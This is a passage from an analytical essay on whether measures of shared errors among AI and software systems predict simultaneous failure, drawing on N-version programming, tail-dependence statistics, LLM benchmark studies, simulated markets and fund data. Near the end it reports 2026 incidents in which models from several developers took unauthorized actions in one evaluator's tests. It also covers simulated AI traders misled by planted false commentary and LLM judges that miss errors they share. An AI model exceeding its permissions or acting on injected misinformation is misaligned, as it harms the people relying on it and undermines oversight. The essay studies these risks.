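An outage can also go undetected in the ratio. If each person applies to only one employer, a fault can stop all ten employers without failing anyone twice, so the auditor has no repeated outcomes to calculate a ratio from. The pymetrics records are close to this case, since most people in them applied only once.

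### First example: the ratio falls and the outages continue

Two lenders' systems each misjudge 5% of borrowers, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. When two systems have the same error rate p and correlation ρ,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

which here is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.01675. Dividing by the independence baseline of 0.0025 gives a homogenization ratio of 6.7. The lenders then retrain their systems on separate data, and the errors become independent. The ratio drops to 1, and the number of borrowers whom both systems misjudge falls from 1,675 to 250 in every 100,000. That is a real gain for those borrowers.

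Both systems also run on the same cloud host, which has a 0.001 chance of stopping on any given day. When it stops, neither lender can process an application. The chance of at least one joint stoppage in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31

or 31%. Neither p nor ρ appears in this formula, so the chance is 31% before the retraining and 31% after it.

An auditor might include outages in the ratio by counting everyone who applied on a day when the systems were down as failed by both. Over a long period, this would raise the ratio from 1 to about 1.35. But the effect shrinks as the ordinary failure rate rises. If each system rejected 42% of people, as the pymetrics models did, the same outages would raise the ratio only to about 1.002.

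The lenders could instead keep their systems unchanged but move one to a second host. If the two hosts are equally reliable and stop independently, the probability that both stop on the same day is 0.001², or one in a million.

| Arrangement | Homogenization ratio | Chance of a joint stoppage in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors, one host | 6.7 | 31% |
| Independent errors, one host | 1 | 31% |
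| Correlated errors, two hosts | 6.7 | 0.04% |
| Independent errors, two hosts | 1 | 0.04% |

The second host cuts the risk of a joint stoppage by a factor of more than 800 but leaves the ratio unchanged. It also raises the chance that at least one lender stops during the year from 31% to 52%, which matters if one failure is enough to cause the loss.

A defender of the score could fairly object that the example assumes its conclusion, because the host doesn't affect how the systems judge borrowers. The score might reveal more about simultaneous failure where one cause produces both the everyday errors and the rare disasters. Software engineers have studied a version of that problem for forty years.

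### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions at once and takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong together.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with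 those of a trusted version.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more programs failed together 704 times, while the published failure rates give less than one expected case under the same assumption. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

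Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Students from both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher can't be the whole explanation.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters still attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

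A recent replication found a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 trial cases. In a million tests, two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometrical error, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the coding agent did not eliminate the shared failures.

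Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority of three failed 131 times, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. Diversity can therefore be useful even when the ratio is well above 1. Ron and colleagues say they did not test failures such as network outages, and voting among three programs does not help if all three have lost their connection.

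Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separate work can produce joint failures. Imagine every program that a population of programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. A program picked at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs picked separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

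P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the independence baseline, and the second, the variance of θ, is the excess. The excess disappears only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compare the programs to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

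Dividing by the baseline gives the homogenization ratio for a random pair, 1 + Var(θ)/(E[θ])². This ratio can be very large even when no input would be expected to make most programs fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails about twice in 10,000 runs, and the ratio for a pair is about 145. A majority vote among five programs would be about 100 times as reliable as a single program, but a designer who assumed independent failures would expect it to be more than 100,000 times as reliable.

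In the auditor's table, θ can vary across people, because some borrowers are hard for any lender to judge, and across days, because hosts stop working and markets fall. A homogenization ratio pooled over ordinary days mostly reflects the variation across people, but the risk of simultaneous failure comes from the variation across days. Either variance can be large while the other is almost zero.

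### Second example: the same correlation with different worst days

The next example favors the score by calculating it from same-day breakdowns, the events that matter. Ten systems each break down on 1% of days, and the breakdowns of any two have a correlation of 0.1. Any two systems therefore break down together on 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109 of days, so the pairwise ratio is 0.00109 / 0.0001 = 10.9.

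One explanation is that some days are harder than others. Each day has its own failure probability θ, and the systems fail independently at that rate. Suppose θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average failure rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between any two systems is 1/(a + b + 1). To match the example, a must be 0.09 and b must be 8.91. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is then

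E[θ¹⁰] = (0.09/9) × (1.09/10) × (2.09/11) × … × (9.09/18) ≈ 0.00000026

or about once in 3.8 million days, which is more than 10,000 years.

Alternatively, the correlation could come from a common shock. With probability c, something stops all ten systems at once. On other days each fails independently with probability q. Matching the same failure rate p and correlation ρ gives

c = ρp/(1 − p + ρp) = 0.001/0.991 ≈ 0.00101

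q = p(1 − ρ) = 0.009

All ten systems now fail together about once in 990 days, or every 2.7 years. Each system fails on 0.00101 + 0.99899 × 0.009 = 0.01 of days, and any two fail together on 0.00101 + 0.99899 × 0.009² = 0.00109 of days, as before.

An auditor who knew the failure rates and every pairwise correlation exactly could not tell which model was true. Yet the chance that all ten fail differs between the two models by a factor of about 3,800. Both models fit Eckhardt and Lee's framework. In the shock model, θ is 0.009 on almost all days and 1 on the rest.

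| Systems that fail on the same day | Hard days (beta distribution) | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| At least three | 0.74% | 0.11% |
| At least five | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| All ten | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 990 |

Which model is more dangerous depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. If three are enough, as with the payment companies in the previous section, the hard-days model is nearly seven times as dangerous as the common-shock model. The common-shock model is more dangerous only when a disaster takes five or more failures.

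Suppose a regulator halves the correlation to 0.05, which lowers the pairwise ratio from 10.9 to about 6. In the shock model, all ten systems then fail together about once in 1,980 days, half as often as before. In the hard-days model, the interval grows from 3.8 million days to about 414 million, so the risk falls by a factor of more than 100. The same improvement in the score can therefore mean very different improvements in safety. Even after this change, total failure in the shock model is about 1,900 times as likely as it was in the hard-days model before the change.

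The full homogenization ratio for ten systems would distinguish the two models, because its numerator is the chance that all ten fail. But the auditor would need to know how often all ten fail to calculate the ratio, and would not need the ratio once they knew that.

### Tail dependence and common causes

Statisticians use *tail dependence* to describe whether extreme events arrive together. Let X and Y be the shares of decisions that two systems get wrong on a given day. Tail dependence asks how likely Y is to have one of its worst days when X has one of its worst, as the definition of "worst" becomes stricter. In symbols,

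λ = lim P(Y > y_u | X > x_u) as u approaches 1

where X stays below x_u, and Y below y_u, on a share u of days. If u is 0.99, for example, the formula concerns the worst 1% of days for each system. A λ of 0 means that the most extreme days eventually stop coinciding, and a λ of 1 means that they always coincide.

Correlation combines ordinary and extreme days in one number, so it does not determine λ. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, λ is 0 under a joint normal distribution but about 0.25 under a joint Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann accept correlation as a natural measure for normal distributions and their close relatives, but argue that risk managers have to look beyond it. The t distribution is one of those relatives, so correlation is not enough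 even there. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single coefficient could describe joint software errors.

If one of the ten systems has broken down, the chance that any particular other has also broken down is 10.9% in both models. But the chance that all nine others have broken down is one in 38,000 in the hard-days model and one in ten in the shock model.

Very small correlations can also add up. If there are two groups of 100 systems, and the failures of any two systems have a correlation of only 0.01, the total number of failures in one group has a correlation of about 0.5 with the total in the other. This happens because independent variation tends to cancel out in the totals, while shared variation accumulates. Cooke, Kousky and Joe warn that such "micro correlations" can also increase tail dependence, though they say the conditions for this are poorly understood. A pairwise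 ratio close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a large number of systems won't fail together.

Reliability engineers usually start from the causes of failure. In a *common-cause model*, they divide each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those it shares with others. The simplest version, the beta-factor model (no relation to the beta distribution), assumes that a fixed fraction of failures come from causes that disable every component. The shock model above has this form, with a fraction of 0.00101/0.01, or about 10%. This is almost the same as the correlation of 0.1, which is why halving the correlation also halved the risk. If engineers know that common shocks cause all the dependence, they can estimate the tail risk almost directly from the correlation. But they have to study the equipment to know this, because the other model has the same correlation.

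Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate. They point out that hardware designers use spare parts and separate designs, but also look for ways several parts could fail together and change the equipment to prevent them. For the two lenders, this would mean listing the hosts, data suppliers and software updates that both depend on, which nobody could work out from the borrowers they reject.

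### Three thousand quiet days

It might seem simpler to ignore the models and count joint failures. The difficulty is that an auditor has to wait a very long time to establish that something is rare. If the chance of a joint stoppage is r each day, the chance of seeing none in n days is (1 − r)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that r is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs enough quiet days to make 0.999ⁿ no more than 0.05:

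n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 days

That is about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without an event. One year without an event shows only that the daily rate is probably below 1 in 120. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 82 such years.

Having more applicants doesn't shorten the wait. The 3.4 million people in the pymetrics records applied over about four years, so the records hold a lot of evidence about individuals but cover only roughly 1,500 days. Combining ten vendors' logs would give ten times as many days only if the vendors failed independently and at similar rates, and the auditor is still trying to establish that independence. Vendors also replace their software, so many of the days without failures would describe products that no longer exist.

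A common shock makes the problem worse, because the dependence can't be observed until the shock arrives. Between shocks, the ten systems in the second example fail independently, and the expected pairwise ratio is 1. The chance of no shock is 69% in one year and 23% in four. An auditor who had four years of data with no shock would probably report no homogenization, even though the systems all stop together every 2.7 years on average.

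Laboratory testing is faster. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use, assuming that the radar met an unusual event every ten minutes. But testers can only run the inputs they think to generate, and random radar readings don't include a power cut or a corrupted update. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. They also argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently at those rates.

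An analyst therefore needs some knowledge of how the systems work to estimate the chance of a rare joint failure. A homogenization score could add to that knowledge if it pointed to the right component.

### When the score would be a useful warning

The score is informative about simultaneous failure when the same component causes everyday errors and fails under stress. Suppose five lenders buy their income data from one supplier. On ordinary days, the supplier misstates the incomes of some self-employed people, and all five lenders reject them. In a recession, the supplier's figures are months out of date for everyone, and all five lenders misjudge most of their borrowers at once. The rejections that the lenders share on ordinary days are then an early sign of the weakness that makes them fail together in a recession.

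Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 5% of sound borrowers. The supplier's mistakes cause all five lenders to refuse the same 2% of sound borrowers, and the lenders' other errors are independent. Each pair of lenders then has a ratio of about 8.4. If three of the lenders switch to three new suppliers whose mistakes are independent, only one of the ten pairs still shares its data. The average pairwise ratio falls to about 1.7, and stale figures from the original supplier affect two lenders instead of five. In this case the score and the tail risk both fall, provided that the new suppliers' data doesn't all go out of date in the same recession.

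The result depends on how the lenders lowered the score. If the original supplier corrects its records for self-employed people, the everyday errors that the lenders share disappear and every pairwise ratio falls to 1. Fewer sound borrowers are rejected, but all five lenders still depend on one supplier, and its figures will still be out of date in a recession. An auditor who treated a lower score as the target would record a complete success and stop looking, missing the shared supplier they would have found by investigating why the score was high.

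The stored game results may explain some of the repeated rejections, but the pymetrics records don't show whether those results would also cause a breakdown. To find out, auditors would need to keep the date of each decision, measure how much the systems' errors rise and fall together from day to day, and check whether the component that causes the repeated rejections also causes the days when errors rise together.

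## Checking the link against experiments, market data and incidents

To test whether a homogenization score predicts simultaneous failure, researchers would have to measure how alike a set of AI systems are under normal conditions, and then see whether the most similar ones fail together in a crisis. So far, researchers have mostly either measured similarity on everyday tasks or simulated a crisis. Economists who use real market data have actual crises to study, but they can only guess which investors were using AI.

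### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, for each pair of language models, how often both chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards. The one run by the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

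When two models both missed a question on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would produce a match a third of the time, since each question has three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no stated connection between them.

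This measure ignores how often both models are wrong, so, like the homogenization ratio, it can rise while shared mistakes become rarer.

Kim and colleagues then asked which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. The figures below, in percentage points, come from their regressions. The last row adds the effect of each model's accuracy to the extra effect of both being accurate.

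| Feature of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same basic architecture | No data | 7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 | 5.0 |

On both the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more. An organization that moves to a second company's model may therefore gain some independence, but less than it would expect from counting vendors.

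Accurate models may also agree for reasons other than shared training. A question may mislead careful models into the same wrong answer, while weaker ones guess at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to being right. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because every model that gave the correct answer would appear to have made the same error. As models improve, misleading questions and faulty answer keys probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

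In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models attempted more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 (about 1.3%) wrong. On those questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from guessing, to 100%.

Shared errors also weaken oversight when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' answers. A judge marked a wrong answer correct when it had made the same mistake itself. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, and some judges markedly overrated models from their own company. This result is the study's most directly relevant to simultaneous failure, because using several safety checks adds little if they all miss the same outputs.

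The researchers also simulated a job market, using 20 language models to score 60 real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none, a homogenization ratio of roughly 60. The researchers note that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

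The result changed when each firm had one job to fill and kept making offers until someone accepted. With 60 applicants for 30 jobs, half were hired whichever models the firms used. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, as Peng and Garg, who also worked on this study, had predicted in their work on matching markets. Firms did best with the latest model from each developer. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

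These results are good evidence that language models from different companies share many errors. They don't show whether errors surge on particular days, because each model answered a fixed set of questions once. The models are also several generations old by late 2026.

### Are more capable models more alike?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross, Eric So and colleagues tested newer models as stock traders. Seven models each responded to 64 invented scenarios, which varied the recent price trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its true value. The researchers averaged five responses from each model to each scenario.

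The researchers divided each model's trading into two parts. If a share worth $120 costs $100, the buying that responds to the $20 gap is "corrective", because it pushes the price towards its true value. The rest is the model's reaction to everything else. They measured how closely the remainders matched within each of the 21 pairs of models.

The more capable the two models were on average, the more closely their remainders matched. This held for capability measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001), and by ratings from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena (p = 0.001). Sharing a provider made no significant difference (p = 0.28 and p = 0.39).

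Correlation matters here because it limits what a crowd of traders can average away. If N traders' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join, so the second is a floor. Ross and colleagues estimated this floor at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

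| Number of models | Variance at the estimated correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Ten models achieve nearly all the reduction that a thousand would. But the floor describes ordinary-sized swings in invented scenarios. The same correlation can go with very different chances of total failure, as in the previous section's two models of ten systems.

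The finding about capability rests on little data. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the observations. Standard tests that treat the pairs as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

The finding about providers is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If the seven in the experiment came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. Three pairs are far too few to rule out a provider effect, and Kim and colleagues, using many more models, found such an effect on both leaderboards. Ross and colleagues' data are compatible with their conclusion that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures, but don't establish it.

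It is also unclear how much of the shared remainder is error. The researchers removed only each model's response to the price gap, but the scenarios also contained trends and analysts' views. Two capable models that respond to an analyst's view in the same sensible way would have correlated remainders. Ross and colleagues accept that this part of a model's behaviour can be well reasoned, so a high correlation is dangerous only when the shared reasoning is wrong.

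The paper checks the variance floor by repeatedly drawing groups of two to eight models from a set of seven, allowing the same model to appear more than once in a group. Copies of one model always agree, so this sampling creates a floor of its own. Even if the seven models were fully independent, the variance would level off at about 0.003. The check therefore supports the estimate less than the close match in the paper suggests.

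### Good information, then false information

Ross and colleagues next put language models into a simulated market with a single share. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after 33 rounds and fell to 90 after 66. Each market contained copies of one model and "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The researchers ran each set-up five times.

When the models had accurate information, adding more of them to the market kept the price closer to the true value. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously. All the copies agreed with one another, which helped the market because they were right.

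The researchers then gave every trader eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. The gap between price and true value grew as models replaced noise traders. It was five to seven times as large in a market made up entirely of models as in one with only noise traders. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction.

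For comparison, the researchers ran the same market with eight harmless comments per round, and every order from all three models pushed the price the right way. An auditor who counted wrong-way orders as failures in that version would have found none, and so could not have calculated a homogenization ratio. But the same models went wrong together when their shared source of information was false.

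The test was deliberately extreme. Real commentary is rarely unanimous, and real traders aren't all told to act on it. Noise traders don't read the commentary and so can't be misled by it, which means the comparison partly measures whether a trader reads at all. People given the same eight comments might also have done badly. Each condition ran only three times. Each market contained only one kind of model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have done better.

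Their algebra suggests that mixing model families would help only in part. They divide a model's remainder into three components: one it shares with other models of its family, one that every trader shares and one of its own. Mixing families reduces the first but not the second. The false comments belong to the second component because every trader received them. The simulated traders' identical starting cash and shares also belong to it, since they tended to make the traders run out at about the same time, whichever model they used.

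The first experiment found that capable models behave more alike in invented scenarios, and the second found that copies of a model can fail together when misinformed. Ross and colleagues did not test whether the pairs of models that were most alike in the first experiment did the most damage together in the second. That comparison would come much closer to showing whether a score predicts a tail risk.

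### Different on calm days, alike in a crash

An auditor can also make the opposite error and find plenty of variety on calm days among systems that will act alike in a crisis. Qiu and Han (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*. They describe an AI trader as having two layers. The first turns raw market data into features, such as a trend or a sign of panic. The second adds up the weighted features to forecast the next price change. Traders can share the first layer, for example because they use the same foundation model, and still weight the features differently.

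Suppose two traders both notice company news and panic selling. One expects a piece of news to raise the price, while the other expects the same news to lower it. Both expect panic to push the price down.

| | Calm day | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Company news | 1 | 1 |
| Panic selling | 0 | 10 |
| First trader's forecast (news − panic) | +1 | −9 |
| Second trader's forecast (−news − panic) | −1 | −11 |

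Two traders may always trade in opposite directions on calm days and still both sell in a crash. An auditor with records of only a thousand calm days would conclude that the traders were almost complete opposites.

The invented numbers show that this can happen, and Qiu and Han put forward the general claim as a hypothesis. Their mathematical argument sets a ceiling on how far two forecasts can differ in market state S:

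|fᵢ(S) − fⱼ(S)| ≤ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ · ‖hᵢ(S)‖ + ‖θⱼ‖ · ‖hᵢ(S) − hⱼ(S)‖

Here f is a trader's forecast, h its features and θ its weights. If two traders have the same features, the second term disappears and the upper bound on their disagreement falls. But the first term remains, and it can grow in a crash, when the features take extreme values. Under this formula, shared features can therefore reduce disagreement during stress, but they need not. In the example, the forecasts are as far apart in the crash as on the calm day, and the traders become dangerous because both forecasts are now negative.

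Qiu and Han have designed a simulation to test this hypothesis. It would compare two groups of traders whose forecasts differ by about the same amount on average. Traders in one group would have similar features and different weights, while those in the other would have different features. Both groups would trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. If the hypothesis is right, the two groups will behave alike during the calm period, but the group with similar features will sell together during the shocks and cause larger losses.

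They also point out that any measure of similarity depends on which market conditions the analyst includes. An average over past days gives little weight to crashes because there have been few of them. The analyst could instead choose a set of conditions that includes extreme ones, or give stressful conditions extra weight. Anyone who calculates a homogenization score makes the same choice, and makes it by default when averaging over ordinary applicants.

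In a European Central Bank research bulletin, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) show that similar software can produce different behaviour. They simulated investors in a mutual fund who must decide whether to cash in their shares. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do, and if it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone leaves. In between, the fund survives only if enough investors stay, so each has to guess what the others will do.

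Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error what each action tends to pay. These investors all cashed in, even when the economy was strong. The researchers call this a hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids every stove. An investor who stays in a fund that fails gets nothing and learns to leave. Leaving always pays a little, so the program has no reason to try staying again and learn that staying usually pays more.

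The other investors were identical language models with identical instructions. None of them cashed in when the economy was strong, but in the middle range some did and others didn't. Their choices differed because the instructions gave them no basis for predicting what the others would do, and their reasoning led them to different guesses.

Counting distinct models would not help predict these results, since the identical language models disagreed with one another. When Anand and colleagues sent each language model its own slightly inaccurate signal about the economy, the models converged in their beliefs and took the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to the signals. More varied inputs can therefore produce more uniform behaviour, although this result comes from one simulated fund and two kinds of program, with no real investors.

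### What US fund holdings can and can't show

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (not the ESRB paper of the same name), begin with the holdings that large US investment managers report to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. They measure how similar two managers' portfolios are on a scale where 0 means no holdings in common and 1 means identical proportions of every holding.

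Average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 from late 2016 to 2022, a small but statistically significant change. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. In the second and third quarters of 2020, during the COVID-19 crisis, average similarity reached 0.131, about a third above its usual level for late 2016 to 2022.

These figures describe observed portfolios, but they don't show that AI made the portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen divided the periods at late 2016 because asset managers were starting to use deep learning, but other things changed in those years too. More money may have gone into index funds. Price changes can also make portfolios more alike without anyone trading. If the largest company in everyone's portfolio doubles in value, its share of each portfolio rises.

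The researchers tried to deal with this by counting company filings that mention AI. They report a correlation of 0.55 between the annual count and portfolio similarity (p < 0.01). A correlation that size would not normally be significant with only ten or twelve annual observations, and two series that both rise over time are often correlated anyway. They also used a statistical method that predicts each manager's AI use partly from how much it once held in the 50 most popular stocks. They acknowledge that these past holdings could equally identify managers who follow an index. After several further checks, they describe their evidence of causation as suggestive.

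One of their tests directly addresses whether behavior in calm periods predicts behavior in stressful ones. If managers who use AI share the same errors all the time, their returns should be about as close together in a crisis as in calm markets. Among managers who disclosed using AI, the spread of returns was 1.08 times as large in stressful quarters as in calm ones, which was not a statistically significant change. Among other managers, it was 1.41 times as large.

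If that pattern is real, similarity among AI users on calm days would be a fair guide to their similarity in a crisis, contrary to Qiu and Han's hypothesis. But the test could easily miss a real change, because the data include few stressful quarters and a quarterly return can fail to show a week in which everyone sold and then bought back.

Meng and Chen's most striking figure, that AI could make extreme losses 18–54% larger, comes from a model. In the model, a mispricing affects a company's true value, for instance by making it more expensive to borrow. AI systems then learn from the altered prices and repeat their mistake. The strength of this loop is

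r = φρβ/λ′

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how alike their signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into true values and λ′ is how far trading moves prices. The loop multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r). Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives multipliers of 1.18 and 1.54. A loss of 10% would become one of 11.8% to 15.4%.

Nobody observed these larger losses. They come from a model whose inputs the researchers estimated indirectly, and they regard β, which they put at 0.28, as the least certain. They inferred it from how slowly prices return to estimates of true value, but slow learning by investors could have the same effect. If the real β were half as large, the amplification would be roughly 8–21%. Without feedback (β = 0), similarity among the AI systems would still make prices more volatile in the model, but it would not amplify extreme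 losses. The paper's minute-by-minute accounts of crashes also come from the model, because the researchers had no data on trading within the day.

They argue that dependence on AI can make the danger outlast the similarity between AI systems. Managers who rely on AI get less practice at judging investments themselves, and their skill declines, so they cannot simply return to human judgement if a regulator later makes the systems less alike. In a simulation, AI use took about eight years to spread and more than fifteen to reverse. A regulator could therefore record a lower homogenization score years before the market regained its earlier resilience.

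The mechanism is plausible, and the researchers cite evidence that airline pilots' manual skills fade when they rely on automation. Their evidence from finance is weaker. They counted words about AI and human judgement in investment advisers' filings, which can't show whether anyone's skill has declined. They concede that managers may sensibly be focusing on other things, in which case the skill could return quickly.

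They also argue that, in models like theirs, only a lasting change such as lost skill can make the danger persist. That is hard to reconcile with their account of why managers adopt AI, in which a manager who differs from colleagues and does badly risks being fired. Once everyone uses AI, each manager has a reason to keep using it even if what first attracted them is gone. Habit and career worries could therefore keep a monoculture in place without any loss of skill.

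### Similarity before a real crisis

The nearest thing to a test of prediction with real crises uses data on money flowing into emerging markets. In *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy*, Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026) studied 19 countries from 2000 to 2024. They measured how closely investment positions in each country had tracked a global benchmark over the previous eight quarters, then tested whether this similarity made the country more sensitive to surprise changes in US interest rates.

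Similarity among investors made no detectable difference in calm periods. It had a large and statistically significant effect (p = 0.03) in periods of stress, when the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, was above 30. Toledo and colleagues take this as evidence that similar investors withdraw together in a crisis. If they are right, similarity measured beforehand can help predict what happens under stress, even if it has no detectable effect while markets are calm.

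There are several reasons for caution. The measure captures investors moving together for any reason, and it begins in 2000, long before most funds used modern AI. The result loses significance when the researchers leave out the 2008–09 crisis (p = 0.10) or define crises by calendar year rather than the VIX (p = 0.20). It also concerns average flows during stressful periods, not rare, very large flows. When the researchers tested whether similarity made flows more variable in a crisis, the estimate had the expected sign but was far from significant (p = 0.29).

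The draft also appears to contradict itself. It defines a positive interest-rate surprise as one that loosens US policy, and the dependent variable as money flowing into a country. Under those definitions, the negative coefficient means that similarity *increases* inflows after US policy tightens in a crisis, the opposite of the draft's interpretation. One of the variables may be mislabelled. Until this is resolved, the result is weak evidence.

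### Would a score have flagged these incidents?

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, though not an AI failure, was a clear case of failure from a common cause, because the organizations it hit had little else to do with one another.

Suppose an auditor had scored the software's everyday work beforehand by checking whether different customers' copies missed the same malicious files. The homogenization ratio would have been close to its maximum, because copies of one product would miss mostly the same files. That would have correctly indicated a shared dependency, but the ratio would have been just as high in all the months when nothing went wrong, and the auditor could have found the dependency more easily from CrowdStrike's customer list.

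A score based on decisions about people would not have captured the risk from CrowdStrike, just as the two lenders' score in the previous section did not capture their shared cloud host. Neither kind of score would have shown how CrowdStrike released its updates or how long customers would need to repair their machines, and the size of the loss depended heavily on both.

The AI test incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. Models from different developers took unauthorized actions during tests run by one evaluator, Irregular. An evaluator chooses the tasks, instructions and environment, so the failures may not have been independent even though the models came from different developers.

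There are at least two possible common causes. Something about the tests may have led the models to exceed permissions they would have respected elsewhere. Or the models may already have shared a tendency to exceed permitted limits in pursuing a task, perhaps because their developers train them in similar ways. The first would be a problem with one organization's tests, while the second could affect the models wherever people use them.

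A homogenization score calculated from ordinary work would not have revealed either cause. Multiple-choice questions and job applications give a model no opportunity to exceed its permissions, so they can't show which models would. A score calculated from the tests themselves would have shown that models from several developers failed, but only afterwards. It also could not have distinguished between the two explanations, because all the models faced the same evaluator.

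To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same models in another evaluator's environment and run other models in Irregular's. If the behaviour appeared only in Irregular's environment, whichever models were run, the tests would be the likely cause. If the same models showed it in both environments and other models did not, buying from several developers would offer little protection against it.

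## Choosing a remedy and testing which risk it lowers

No experiment has shown that lowering a homogenization score makes simultaneous failure less likely. A regulator who has to act anyway can work out what each remedy would change and then test whether it reduces each of the two harms.

One example can illustrate most of the remedies. Ten employers buy the same screening software, which recommends 600 of 1,000 applicants for interview. All ten employers reject the other 400, so the homogenization ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4¹⁰, or about 3,800. Whenever the vendor's service stops, all ten stop screening.

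### Lotteries

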